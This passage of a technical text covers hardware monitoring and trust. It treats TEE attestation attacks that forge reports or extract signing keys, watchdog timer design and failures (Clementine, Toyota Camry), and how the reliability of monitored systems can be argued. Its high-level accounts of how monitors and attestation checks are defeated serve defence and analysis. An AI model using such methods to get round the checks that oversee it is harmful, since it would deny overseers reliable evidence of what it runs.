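One stolen key therefore threatens people who have never used the compromised machine. Suppose a customer's service is meant to run in a well-guarded data centre, and the customer accepts reports from any genuine Intel processor. An attacker can buy a processor, extract its key at home, and use the key to sign a report for a fake server, so the data centre's guards can't prevent the attack. Intel can revoke the key if it learns of the theft, but the forged reports look normal.

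On AMD's machines, Chuang and colleagues extracted secret keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine, even with AMD's newest defence switched on, but they did not report stealing the key that signs AMD's attestation reports, which the security processor handles. Nvidia's protection for AI accelerators failed because Intel's did. The researchers didn't need to extract a key from Nvidia's hardware. They presented an attestation from an Nvidia chip in another computer as if it came from their own machine, alongside a forged Intel report, and ran the work without any protection.

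### Whether physical attacks should count

Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks lie outside their threat models. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it therefore planned no mitigations, and Intel said in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research did not change its earlier position. Schneier objected that physical access is exactly what trusted execution environments are supposed to protect against.

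The companies are right that their technical documents had excluded such attacks. But TEEs are usually sold on the promise that customers need not trust the cloud provider, which has physical possession of the servers. Under the threat model, as Asad and colleagues describe it, the customer trusts a company as the host of the hardware but distrusts the same company as the operator of the hypervisor. This makes sense if the danger is a hacker who has taken over the hypervisor remotely, but much less sense if it is a dishonest provider, a bribed technician or a government that can order the provider to cooperate.

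The exclusion is hardest to defend for some blockchain networks. Chuang and colleagues point out that these networks let anyone join with any machine that presents a valid attestation. The person with a motive to attack owns the machine and may keep it at home, so the network can't rely on physical security.

A full repair will probably take new hardware. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. As a stopgap, several schemes certify who has possession of a machine. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) proposes that an organisation sign the unique identifier of each chip it manages. Customers would check this certificate as well as the manufacturer's, which takes about five milliseconds. The scheme would reject a report signed with a key from the attacker's own processor, because the manufacturer's certificate ties each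 key to one chip. But customers would have to trust the organisation to guard its machines, even if it is the cloud provider, which the TEE was meant to exclude.

### New attacks in 2026

In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues published *DDRop*, another attack on DDR5 servers. They used a device made from about $159 worth of parts to make some memory updates disappear, so that the processor kept using old data. On Intel's TDX, they gave a virtual machine with a back door the launch measurement of a legitimate one, and the hardware signed it. In this case the signing key stayed secret, but the signed record was false. An attacker needs brief physical access only once, to install the device, and can do the rest through software.

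The "out of scope" reply does not cover an attack called Mior, which researchers at ETH Zurich made public in November. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the attack requires control of the server's hypervisor and firmware, both of which AMD's threat model treats as untrusted. It also uses a device such as a graphics card, but requires no tampering with the memory modules. The researchers could read and change a protected virtual machine's memory, and could make a malicious virtual machine produce the attestation report of a harmless one. The memory attack worked in all 1,000 attempts, though they tested only one processor.

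Mior defeated a self-check by AMD's security processor. When the machine starts, the processor fills in a table that records who may use each page of memory, and the researchers believe it reads the values back to confirm them. They made this check succeed even though part of the real table was never set up. AMD has prepared new firmware and planned to deliver it to server makers in December.

AMD's threat model still excludes attacks that require physical access, but the company sometimes makes them harder when an update can do so. Its firmware now checks at start-up for a kind of memory tampering that researchers demonstrated in 2024. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes, dated December 2025, for another physical attack.

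### A root that cannot change and a root that can be repaired

Read-only code protects a root from attackers, but it also prevents developers from correcting mistakes they find after the chip leaves the factory. A root that accepts updates can be corrected, but an attacker who steals the update key or finds a flaw in the update process can replace it. Designers usually compromise by keeping a small part fixed and having it load larger parts that can change.

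AMD's signing keys show how hard this compromise is to get right. The company's first virtual-machine protection signed reports with one permanent key per chip. An attacker could install old firmware with a known flaw, extract the key, and then forge reports for any firmware version. Updating the firmware afterwards did not help because the key stayed the same.

SEV-SNP therefore gives each firmware version its own key. Let *S* be a secret in the chip's fuses, and number the versions of a piece of firmware from 0 to 255. In simplified form, the read-only code gives version *v* the value

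*k*(*v*) = *S* hashed 255 − *v* times

Version 6 receives *S* hashed 249 times, and version 5 receives it hashed 250 times. Version 6 can compute version 5's value by hashing its own once more, but version 5 cannot compute version 6's, because nobody knows how to run the hash function backwards. If an attacker extracts the value from version 5, AMD can fix the flaw in version 6, which in effect gives the chip a new key without changing its fuses. Customers can then refuse reports from anything older.

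This works only while *S* stays secret. Shen and Qin showed that software running on outdated firmware could extract *S* from first-generation SEV-SNP processors, which let them forge reports for every firmware version, including future ones. The flaws were in the chip's read-only code and in the protection of its fuses. AMD had patched the initial weakness in 2021, but no firmware update can replace a secret that has leaked from a chip's fuses, so customers can only stop accepting that chip.

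Caliptra's developers are looking for ways to make more of the root replaceable. Manufacturers usually treat a chip's identity as permanent, but CHIPS Alliance (2026) listed a conference talk by two Microsoft engineers on letting a chip generate a new one from its internal secrets. This would help if a derived key leaked, but those secrets and the circuitry that protects them would still have to stay safe.

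### Whether the chip serves its owner

A chip that prevents an attacker from changing a computer's software may also prevent the owner from doing so. If the manufacturer holds the only signing key, verified boot will reject an operating system the owner wrote, or a fix for a device the manufacturer no longer supports. Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, called this use of the technology "treacherous computing" because it gives the manufacturer, rather than the owner, control of the computer.

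A separate concern is that companies can use attestation to refuse service to people whose computers run unapproved software. *TPM-Attest* proposes using attestation against cheating in computer games. The player's computer would prove to the game company that its software is unmodified, which could replace intrusive anti-cheat programs. Other players would benefit, but in this threat model the computer's owner is the adversary. A bank or a film distributor could require similar proof.

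Better engineering cannot remove this problem, because the same attestation feature that stops a cloud provider from lying to a customer about a server also stops a player from lying to a game company about a PC. The important questions are who controls the keys and who can insist on seeing a report. Attestation can also compromise privacy, since AMD's reports normally include a number that identifies the individual chip. AMD offers cloud providers an alternative key whose certificates omit this number, but schemes like Sakurai's need the number to work.

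OpenTitan and Caliptra address the problem of control with "ownership transfer", which lets a new owner take over the authority to approve the chip's software. Google says this gives owners full control of their update schedules. This is an improvement for a cloud company that buys thousands of chips. Laptop users benefit only if the manufacturer passes control to them, and even then a game company could block them for running software it hasn't approved.

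## Watchdog timers

A root of trust checks software as it starts, so it does not detect later failures, such as a bug that sends the program into an endless loop or electrical noise that corrupts the processor's state. Machines that must recover from such failures without human help usually have a watchdog timer, which resets the computer unless the software keeps restarting the timer. It is one of the simplest final layers of monitoring in engineering, and that simplicity limits the faults it can catch.

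### A counter and a deadline

A basic watchdog contains a counter that runs down at a steady rate. The software regularly sets the counter back to its starting value, which engineers call "kicking the dog". If the counter reaches zero, the watchdog sends a signal to the processor's reset line, and the computer restarts.

Suppose a program controls a motor in a loop. On each pass it reads the sensors, adjusts the motor, updates a display and restarts the watchdog. The motor needs new instructions at least every 5 milliseconds, so the watchdog is set to time out after 5 milliseconds. If its counter ticks two million times a second, that requires a starting value of 10,000. A working program always finishes its pass in time, but one that gets stuck reading a sensor never reaches the restart instruction, so the watchdog resets it.

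The worst moment for a program to hang is just after it restarts the timer, because the full timeout must then pass before the watchdog acts. The timeout *T* must therefore be shorter than *D*, the longest time the machine can run uncontrolled and still be stopped safely.

For example, suppose a robot arm is moving at 1 metre per second towards a wall 30 centimetres away when its software hangs. The brakes need 10 centimetres to stop the arm, so they must receive the signal within the first 20 centimetres, which makes *D* 200 milliseconds. A timeout of 100 milliseconds leaves a good margin, but with a timeout of 500 milliseconds the arm would hit the wall at full speed. The timeout signal must go to the brakes as well as the processor, because the computer may take several seconds to restart.

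A timeout can also be too short. Healthy software is sometimes slow, especially during start-up, when it may have to test the computer's memory. If start-up takes longer than the timeout, the watchdog resets the computer before the program can restart the timer, and this repeats forever. Some watchdogs therefore allow more time before the first timer restart than between later ones.

### Software that is broken but busy

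*Great Watchdog Timers For Embedded Systems* (Ganssle, 2011) explains that a crashed program is less likely to stop than to jump to a random place in memory and keep executing whatever instructions it finds there. Such a program may accidentally restart the watchdog or switch it off. Most refinements of the basic design deal with this danger.

One safeguard is a more complicated restart signal, and many chips require two different values in the right order. Without this, a bug that wrote the number 10,000 to every address in memory, over and over, would keep restarting the simple watchdog described above. Ganssle notes that programs for testing memory often write the same two values as one popular restart signal, so a memory test that ran out of control could keep a watchdog using that signal from ever timing out.

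A window watchdog also resets the computer if the software restarts the timer too early. Crashed code that happens to execute the restart instruction will probably do so much more or less often than the healthy program did. One Freescale chip has a mode that accepts a restart only in the last quarter of the timeout. With a 100-millisecond timeout, the software has to restart the timer between 75 and 100 milliseconds after the previous restart.

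Programmers can also check that the program runs in the right order. In Ganssle's version, the program sets a variable to 5555 at the start of its main loop. A first checkpoint adds 1111 and continues only if the result is 6666. A second checkpoint, at the end of the loop, adds 2222, restarts the watchdog only if the result is 8888, and then sets the variable to zero. Code that jumps straight to the second checkpoint gets the wrong total and halts, and the watchdog then times out. A jump that lands exactly on the restart instruction restarts the watchdog once, so Ganssle checks the variable again immediately afterwards.

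Stray code could also change the watchdog's settings. Some chips prevent this by letting software write the settings only once after each reset. But one chip with this protection still let software change the address where the processor resumes after a reset, so a crashed program could make it resume in the wrong place. On another chip, software could not disable the watchdog but could change its other settings.

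Most watchdogs built into a processor chip count the ticks of the processor's own clock. If a bad solder joint stops that clock, the processor and its watchdog stop together, which is a common-cause failure. An external watchdog with its own clock protects against this fault because it keeps counting.

Some watchdogs have several stages. When the first timer runs out, it interrupts the processor, which then has a short time to save a record of the fault or switch off dangerous equipment. A second timer then resets the computer whether or not this worked. Without that record, engineers have little chance of finding a rare fault. But Ganssle warns against relying on the interrupt alone. On one family of processors, a crash can leave an invalid address in the register that the interrupt needs, and trying to handle the interrupt then halts the processor until it is reset.

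Putting the machine in a safe state doesn't help if crashed software can take the machine out of that state. Ganssle once watched this happen with a gauge that measured the thickness of hot steel using gamma rays. The software crashed, and the watchdog correctly closed a lead shutter over the radioactive source. A company vice-president then put his head in the path of the beam. The crashed code was still executing something, which made the watchdog open the shutter again.

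### A check-in from every task

Most larger control programs consist of several tasks that take turns on the processor. One task can stop working while the others keep running. If the task that restarts the watchdog is still running, the timer never runs out.

In Ganssle's solution, only one task restarts the watchdog, and it first checks all the others. Each task adds one to its own counter whenever it runs. At regular intervals, the watchdog task compares every count with a minimum and a maximum for that task. If all the counts are within their limits, it restarts the timer and sets the counts to zero. Otherwise it halts, and the timer runs out. Programmers can find suitable limits by recording the counts during a day or a week of realistic tests. Tasks that run only once an hour need separate treatment.

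These checks add to the longest delay between a failure and the reset. Suppose the watchdog task checks the counts once a second, the hardware timeout is 1.5 seconds, and one of the tasks should run every 50 milliseconds, about 20 times between checks. If the minimum count is one, the task can run once at the start of a period, die, and still pass the check at the end of it. The watchdog task then restarts the timer, finds the problem a second later, and lets the timer run out. Almost 2.5 seconds pass between the task's death and the reset. With a minimum of 15, the task has to keep running for about 0.7 seconds to pass, which cuts the longest delay to about 1.8 seconds. The designer has to compare this delay with *D*, not the timeout in the chip's data sheet.

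### Watchdogs in space

Spacecraft also need to detect when their radio link to Earth has failed. Many use a command-loss timer, which the onboard software restarts every time a command arrives. If no command arrives for a preset time, the software treats the receiver as failed and switches to spare radio equipment, puts the spacecraft in a safe state, or does both. The timer also runs out if the receiver works but controllers have sent nothing, so they have to send a command before then. The timer is usually software, so it works only while the onboard computer does.

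The Clementine spacecraft showed what can happen when the computer itself hangs. It launched in January 1994 and successfully mapped the Moon for two months before leaving for the asteroid Geographos. Its Honeywell 1750 processor had a built-in watchdog, but the mission did not use it, over the lead software designer's objections.

On 7 May 1994, the processor reported an error in a floating-point calculation. It had handled about 3,000 such errors before, but this time the data reaching Earth became nonsensical and then froze. Controllers sent software resets for 20 minutes without effect before a hardware reset worked. By then almost all the fuel was gone and the spacecraft was spinning at 80 revolutions per minute. The software had probably crashed and left one or more thrusters firing. The mission had to abandon its visit to Geographos.

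The designers had anticipated runaway thrusters and written a timeout to shut them off, but it was part of the software that hung. In effect, the controllers on Earth were Clementine's watchdog, and they took far longer to respond than the fuel lasted. They had plenty of warning, having already sent about 16 hardware resets to revive the computer. Ganssle reports that the software team later wished they had used the watchdog, but thought a simple one might not have caught this failure.

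After Mars Pathfinder landed in 1997, its software repeatedly hung because a low-priority task held a resource that a high-priority task needed, while other tasks kept the low-priority one from finishing. Each time, the watchdog timer reset the computer. The resets did not fix the fault, but they kept the spacecraft usable while engineers found the bug and sent corrected code.

### The Toyota throttle case

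The best-documented dispute about a watchdog concerns the 2005 Toyota Camry. In this car, sensors measure the accelerator pedal's position, and an engine computer uses a motor to move the throttle, the valve that lets air into the engine. The pedal has no mechanical link to the throttle. After many drivers reported that their Toyotas had sped up by themselves, some blamed this system.

In October 2013, an Oklahoma jury heard *Bookout v. Toyota*, a lawsuit over a 2007 crash that injured a Camry's driver and killed her passenger. Michael Barr, who testified for the plaintiffs, set out the case against the car's software in his trial slides, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*. The slides are one side's evidence, but they draw on about 18 months of access to Toyota's source code and on tests with real cars.

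The Camry's main processor ran 24 tasks. One of them, which the court called Task X, calculated how far to open the throttle. It also contained all five "fail-safe modes" meant to limit the engine's power after a fault. The operating system kept a record of which tasks were active, and Barr said changing a single bit in that record could kill a task. If Task X died, another task would keep holding the throttle at the last angle Task X had calculated, whatever the driver did with the accelerator.

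In one test, Task X died while the cruise control was set to 68 miles per hour. The car accelerated past 90, and no safeguard acted for 30 seconds.

According to Barr, the watchdog did not catch this because the software restarted it from a routine that a hardware clock triggered at regular intervals by interrupting the processor. That routine keeps running even if most of the tasks are dead. Barr also said that the design tolerated processor overloads of up to 1.5 seconds, long enough for a car at 60 miles per hour to travel about 40 metres. The software ignored most of the error codes that the operating system could have used to report a dead task. Barr considered the watchdog in Toyota's own 2005 Prius better.

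Barr's slides list what happened after the death of each task:

| Result of the task's death | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| "Not Detected" in at least one vehicle test | 15 |
| Watchdog reset the engine computer | 1 |
| Another safeguard stalled the engine | 2 |
| Another safeguard acted, but only after a change at the accelerator or brake | 4 |
| Engine stalled for mechanical reasons | 2 |

Some of the 15 undetected deaths were more dangerous than others. Eight of the tasks controlled the sparks in the four cylinders, and losing a spark does not open the throttle. Task X belongs to the group of four, not the 15, because a second chip could detect its death when the driver pressed or released the brake. But Barr said that if the driver's foot was already on the brake when the task died, this safeguard would act only after the driver lifted it off completely, which few people would do in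 a runaway car.

*A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety* (Koopman, 2014) gives the general rule that if any single task dies, the software must not restart the watchdog timer. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and another of the plaintiffs' expert witnesses, adds that restarting a watchdog from a timer interrupt is usually a bad sign.

### The chip that nobody had reviewed

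The second chip monitored the main processor and was the last defence if the watchdog missed a fault. Barr said it had never been independently reviewed. A Toyota witness said under oath that the company did not receive the chip's source code and so did not review its design. NASA's investigators had not seen the code either, but Barr's team examined it during the litigation.

Barr argued that the chip could have stopped a runaway car with one extra rule, which would reset the engine computer if the driver was braking and the throttle was not closing. The chip already had the necessary inputs and enough spare capacity. A reset at speed causes only a brief drop in engine power. To apply the rule, the chip would not have to calculate the correct throttle angle, only detect a combination that should never last.

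### What NASA found

In 2010, the US road safety regulator asked NASA to investigate Toyota's system. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) considered two ways in which the electronics might open the throttle wide without recording a fault. One was a precise combination of two electrical faults in the pedal sensors, and the other was a software malfunction in the main processor that the monitoring chip failed to detect. The team searched more than 280,000 lines of code for a path that could start such a malfunction and found none.

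NASA concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings drivers had reported, but added that the lack of proof did not rule out an electronic cause. The transportation secretary, Ray LaHood, left out that caveat and announced that there was no electronic cause. The study's leader told reporters that the team could not call an electronic cause impossible, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sudden acceleration in Toyota vehicles not an electronic issue, U.S. study finds*.

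The pattern of complaints also gave little support to the theory that electronics were to blame. Complaints rose after publicity, but not consistently when Toyota introduced the electronic throttle in its models.

NASA and Barr disagree about the watchdog. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation Appendix C* places the restart instruction in the lowest-priority task, not in a timer interrupt. This is a sensible way to detect an overloaded processor, because the lowest-priority task is the first to miss its turn. But as Koopman points out, it doesn't detect a dead task, which leaves the processor with less to do. So even the watchdog that NASA described would probably have missed the death of Task X. Barr's test results fit his own account better, because the only task whose death triggered a watchdog reset ran every millisecond and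 so is unlikely to have had the lowest priority.

NASA also said the car had memory that corrects its own errors. Barr said Toyota had told NASA this, and that it was untrue of the main processor's memory in the 2005 model. This weakens NASA's reassurance about corrupted data but doesn't affect its search for faults in the code's logic.

### Whether a dead task caused the crash

The jury found against Toyota and awarded $3 million in compensation. Toyota settled before the jury could consider punitive damages, and Koopman notes that the company still disputed that its system was flawed. Toyota's lawyers had argued that the driver pressed the wrong pedal. The plaintiffs pointed to 150 feet of skid marks as a sign that she was braking against an open throttle.

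In 2016, a software engineer who had studied the published trial materials rejected Barr's explanation of the crash. For Task X to be responsible, a bit had to flip, the throttle had to be open at that moment, and the brake safeguard had to fail. The rebuttal went through the possible positions of the driver's foot:

- If her foot was on the accelerator when the task died, pressing the brake would have triggered the safeguard, which closes the throttle to idle about a fifth of a second later.
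- If her foot was already on the brake, Task X would have returned the throttle to idle before it died, because it ran many times a second. The brakes would then have stopped the car.
- If her foot was on neither pedal, the throttle would almost certainly have been at idle already, and otherwise pressing the brake would have triggered the safeguard.

Barr had also suggested that a second memory error might have opened the throttle. According to the rebuttal, nobody had presented evidence of either error. Its author's company has since worked for several carmakers, but its argument against this account of the crash is still strong. Barr acknowledged that he could not identify the specific defect with certainty. He argued that restarting the car erased the evidence, which is plausible but makes the theory very hard to test.

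Barr's team had found faults that could cause unintended acceleration. In *Automobile Safety-Critical Kit (Bookout v. Toyota Motor transcript)* (2013), Peter Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, asked how any manufacturer could show that these faults had played no part in a particular accident. He was replying to a sceptic who said that the crash recorder showed the driver pressing the accelerator, and he asked for a document to support this. According to NASA's report, the 2005 Camry's recorder does not collect data from before a crash, which is a reason to doubt the sceptic's claim.

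The evidence that the watchdog could miss a dead task is much stronger than the evidence that a dead task caused this crash. Tests on real cars support the first claim, while the second depends on a memory error that left no trace. NASA didn't find a software cause, but that doesn't contradict the tests, because NASA was looking for something that would start the malfunction and the tests began with a task that was already dead.

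### Why the timer checks so little

A watchdog checks for a signal that the software is still running, but doesn't check whether its output is correct. A monitor that judged whether the Camry's throttle was at the right angle would have needed the positions of both pedals, the state of the cruise control and rules for combining them. It would have been a second engine computer, with its own software and bugs. A watchdog needs only a counter, a clock and one incoming signal. Engineers can examine something that small completely, as Anderson required of a reference monitor, and this is the main justification for not monitoring the watchdog itself.

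The drawback is that a watchdog misses any fault that doesn't disrupt the program's restart signals. Ganssle notes that a plain watchdog shows that code is running, and a window watchdog shows that it is running at roughly the right speed, but neither detects that a program is working with corrupted data unless the corruption disturbs its timing. A program that adds when it should subtract can still restart the timer on schedule, and so can hostile software.

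Designers can have the program restart the timer only after it confirms that every task has run, that its sensor readings are plausible and that its stored data is intact. These checks are worthwhile, but they run on the processor that may be faulty. The circuit remains as simple as before, but the system's safety now also depends on the code that decides when to restart the timer. That code was the weak point in the Camry. Faults in the output itself need a different kind of protection, such as a separate monitor with its own sensors.

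A reset also fixes only some faults. It clears a flipped bit in working memory but doesn't repair a broken sensor or remove a bug that the same input will trigger again. Ganssle mentions a digital camera whose software could write faulty data to permanent memory, after which the camera crashed at every start. Designers can have the computer count its resets and stay in a safe state after a fixed number. An aircraft has no such state, so its designers may have the monitor switch to a simple backup controller.

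Frequent resets can also hide a serious fault. One company's customers complained that its product had become slow to respond. Engineers found that a badly connected input was crashing the software up to several thousand times a second, and the watchdog was restarting it each time. A warning light or a log of resets would have exposed the problem much sooner.

### Testing the watchdog

A broken watchdog looks the same as a working one until the software hangs. Since nothing monitors it during operation, engineers have to test it at other times.

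The usual way to test a watchdog timer at start-up is to let it run out on purpose. The software sets a flag in memory that survives a reset, stops restarting the timer, and waits. If the watchdog works, the computer resets, and the software finds the flag and continues its normal start-up. If the reset never comes, the software does not operate the machine. A window watchdog needs a second test, in which the software deliberately restarts the timer too early. These tests rely on the software that the watchdog monitors, but only just after a fresh start, while the machine is still idle.

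A start-up test may show only that the processor resets. The same signal may also have to release a brake or open a relay that cuts power to a motor, and relay contacts can weld shut. Maintenance staff therefore trigger a timeout and confirm that the machine reaches its safe state. How often they need to do this depends on how long the machine runs between start-ups. A car can test its watchdog at every start, but in a factory that runs continuously for a year, a watchdog failure in the first week could go unnoticed for the other 51 weeks. How much this gap matters depends on how often the software hangs, so the rate of hangs is part of calculating how reliable a monitored system can be shown to be.

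Some watchdogs leave the factory disabled. Developers have to switch the watchdog off while debugging, because pausing the program would otherwise trigger a reset. They often do this with a jumper, a small removable connector on the circuit board. If the watchdog works only with the jumper in place, the product is left unprotected when a worker forgets to fit the jumper or a bump during shipping knocks it loose. Ganssle recommends the opposite design, where fitting the jumper disconnects the watchdog from the reset line and removing it restores the protection. The watchdog should also keep flashing a light while disconnected, so that developers can see when it would have reset the computer.

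## How reliable a monitored system can be shown to be

Engineers could justify leaving a monitor unwatched by showing beforehand that it and the system it watches will almost never fail together. In civil aviation, the most critical systems are commonly required to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered this reasonable because even if a system met the requirement, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. They were concerned that nobody could show that complex software met the requirement.

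### What testing can establish

The most direct way to measure a failure rate is to run the system and count its failures. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, explain why this cannot work for such low rates. A system that fails once in a billion hours takes a billion hours, on average, to fail once. A year has about 8,766 hours, so a test of one unit would last

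1,000,000,000 ÷ 8,766 ≈ 114,000 years

Testing 10,000 units at once would cut this to about 11 years, but fault-tolerant computers are expensive, and Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford more than ten. Even a billion hours without a failure would leave some doubt, because a system with three times the permitted failure rate would have a 5% chance of passing.

Developers could try to extrapolate a program's reliability from how much it improves as they repair faults. Butler and Finelli did this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. If the trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. The last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years to appear.

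Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem by asking how much confidence a successful test should give. Suppose an observer knows nothing about a program beforehand and sees it run for *t* hours without failing. Under their assumptions, the probability that it will run for at least another *s* hours is

*t* / (*t* + *s*)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the program has an even chance of surviving another 1,000 hours, but only a 0.1% chance of surviving another million. For an even chance of surviving a billion hours, it needs a billion hours of failure-free testing. An observer with good reasons to trust the program can be more optimistic, but that confidence then comes almost entirely from those reasons rather than from the testing.

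Systems that seldom have to act are easier to test. Engineers measure a protection system's reliability by its probability of failure on demand, where a demand is any occasion when the system must act. A reactor's shutdown system might face only a few demands a year, but testers can simulate thousands. This makes it feasible to show that a system fails on no more than about one demand in 10,000.

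### When failure probabilities can be multiplied

Adding a monitor might offer a way past this limit. The failure rates of the main system and the monitor can be multiplied only if their failures are independent, meaning that a failure of the main system makes a failure of the monitor no more likely. In that case, if each fails on one demand in 1,000, both fail together on one in a million.

It can be reasonable to assume that a monitor whose parts wear out will fail independently of the system it monitors. Suppose a factory's control software hangs once every 1,000 hours, and its watchdog timer breaks, on average, after 100,000 hours. If engineers test the watchdog once a year, there is about a 4% chance that it is broken at any given moment, so a hang goes uncaught about once every 2.7 years. Daily tests would cut that chance to about 0.012%, and a hang would go uncaught about once in 950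 years. These estimates multiply the rate of hangs by the chance that the watchdog is broken, which is fair here because a software bug doesn't wear out the watchdog's circuit.

Design faults are different because some demands are harder to handle than others. Suppose that 1% of demands are hard, and that two separately written programs each fail on 10% of the hard ones and never on the rest. Each program then fails on one demand in 1,000, and multiplying the two rates predicts that both will fail on one in 1,000,000. But even if the programs fail independently on the hard demands, both fail on 10% × 10% = 1% of them, which is one demand in 10,000 overall, or 100 times the predicted rate.

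The general formula is

P(both fail) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ + Cov(*θ*₁, *θ*₂)

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the programs' overall failure probabilities, and *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ are their failure probabilities on a particular demand. The covariance is positive when the same demands tend to be hard for both. To use the formula, engineers need to know the covariance, and they usually have no good way to estimate it.

Testing also cannot show that the chance of programs failing together is negligible. Butler and Finelli consider programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the programs failed independently, two would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If two actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal a joint failure. So although an experiment can show that programs do not fail independently, it cannot show that they are independent enough for an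 aircraft.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

The best-known experiment on this question tested N-version programming, in which several teams write programs from the same specification and the computer takes a majority vote on the results. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two universities each write a program for a simple anti-missile system that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. After every program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

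Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, when their individual failure rates would predict only about 127 such tests if the failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically equivalent but can give a different answer after rounding. Others forgot, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. Two programs with this fault used the check in different ways, so one failed 231 tests and the other failed 37, but the first program also failed all 37 of the tests that the second did.

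Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several former students attacked the experiment. They argued that the programming process was casual, that the problem was too small to allow much diversity, and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. They also said that a more disciplined process at UCLA had produced very few identical faults.

Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA researchers had counted identical faults but never tested whether failures were independent. Different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson's programs had also failed less often than those in the UCLA studies that reported failure rates. Most tellingly, a NASA-led group that included one of the critics later tested 20 programs, developed by a method close to UCLA's, and also rejected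 independence. The criticism that students are not professional programmers is fair, but it applies to the UCLA experiments too.

Diversity can still make a system more reliable. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, single programs failed on average on 0.07% of tests, while groups of three that voted failed on 0.004%. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed on about 0.0001%. *Modelling software design diversity*, by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, also found clear evidence that diversity gives some improvement, but it is hard to predict how much a particular system will gain. The question has become practical again because, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports, language models have made it cheap to write many versions of a program, though AI models can also make correlated errors.

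### A monitor that may be perfect

In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) found a way to multiply two probabilities without assuming that failures are independent. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system had about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults. The secondary system was much simpler and did not depend on software, so an assessor might reasonably think it had no design faults.

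Call the complex system the main system and the simple one the monitor. The calculation uses two quantities:

- *p* is the probability that the main system fails on a randomly selected demand.
- *q* is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, which means that there is at least one demand on which it would fail.

"Perfect" here means free of failures that matter for safety, so a perfect monitor can still have a misspelt label on its display. But a monitor built on a mistaken understanding of what safety requires is imperfect, even if it matches its specification exactly. Littlewood and Rushby leave out failures caused by worn or broken hardware, which engineers can account for separately.

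The derivation has four steps:

1. If the main system handles the demand, the reactor is safe. If the monitor is perfect, the reactor is also safe. A failure therefore requires that the main system fails and the monitor is imperfect.
2. An imperfect monitor might still handle this particular demand. Assume pessimistically that it never helps when the main system fails. Then P(both fail) ≤ P(main system fails and monitor is imperfect).
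3. By the definition of conditional probability, the right-hand side equals P(main system fails, given that the monitor is imperfect) × *q*.
4. Learning that the monitor has a fault somewhere says nothing about whether this demand is one on which the main system fails. The first factor is therefore just *p*.

The result is

P(both fail) ≤ *p* × *q*

The last step would be wrong if *q* were the monitor's probability of failing on the demand. A failure of the monitor suggests that the demand is hard, which makes a failure of the main system more likely. Imperfection is a property of the monitor as a whole and is the same for every demand, so knowing that the monitor is imperfect does not indicate whether a particular demand is hard.

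If the main system fails on one demand in 1,000 and the monitor has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the bound on joint failures is one in 100,000 demands. This bound is an average over the possibilities that the monitor is perfect and that it is not. If 100 power stations had separately developed monitors and 99 of the monitors were perfect, those 99 stations would never suffer a joint failure, but the remaining station, which the bound does not identify, might suffer an average of one every 1,000 demands.

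### Doubts that affect both systems

Assessors have to estimate *p* and *q*, and the same doubt may affect both estimates. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the engineers misunderstood the reactor, in which case *p* is 1 in 100 and *q* is 1 in 10. Otherwise, *p* is 1 in 10,000 and *q* is 1 in 1,000. Multiplying the average *p* by the average *q* gives about 4 in 10 million. The correct average of *p* × *q* is about 1 in 100,000, roughly 25 times as high, because *p* and *q* are both high in the same case.

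Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by having assessors estimate a third quantity, *C*, the probability of a fault common to both systems, such as a misunderstood requirement. They assume that such a fault makes both systems fail every time. The bound becomes

*C* + (1 − *C*) × *p* × *q*

where *p* and *q* are now the assessors' average estimates if there is no common fault. For *C* they suggest 1 in 100,000, in line with British nuclear guidance, which sets that value as the limit on claims about common faults.

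| *p* | *q* | *p* × *q* | Bound with *C* = 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | About 2 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | About 1.01 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | About 1.001 in 100,000 |

The top row is Littlewood and Rushby's own example. The other rows show that improving either system beyond this point achieves little. Littlewood and Rushby thought this might mean that people should distrust claims of extreme reliability, or that their own method is too crude, because *C* has to cover both real common faults and links between the assessors' estimates.

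### A monitor that acts when it should not

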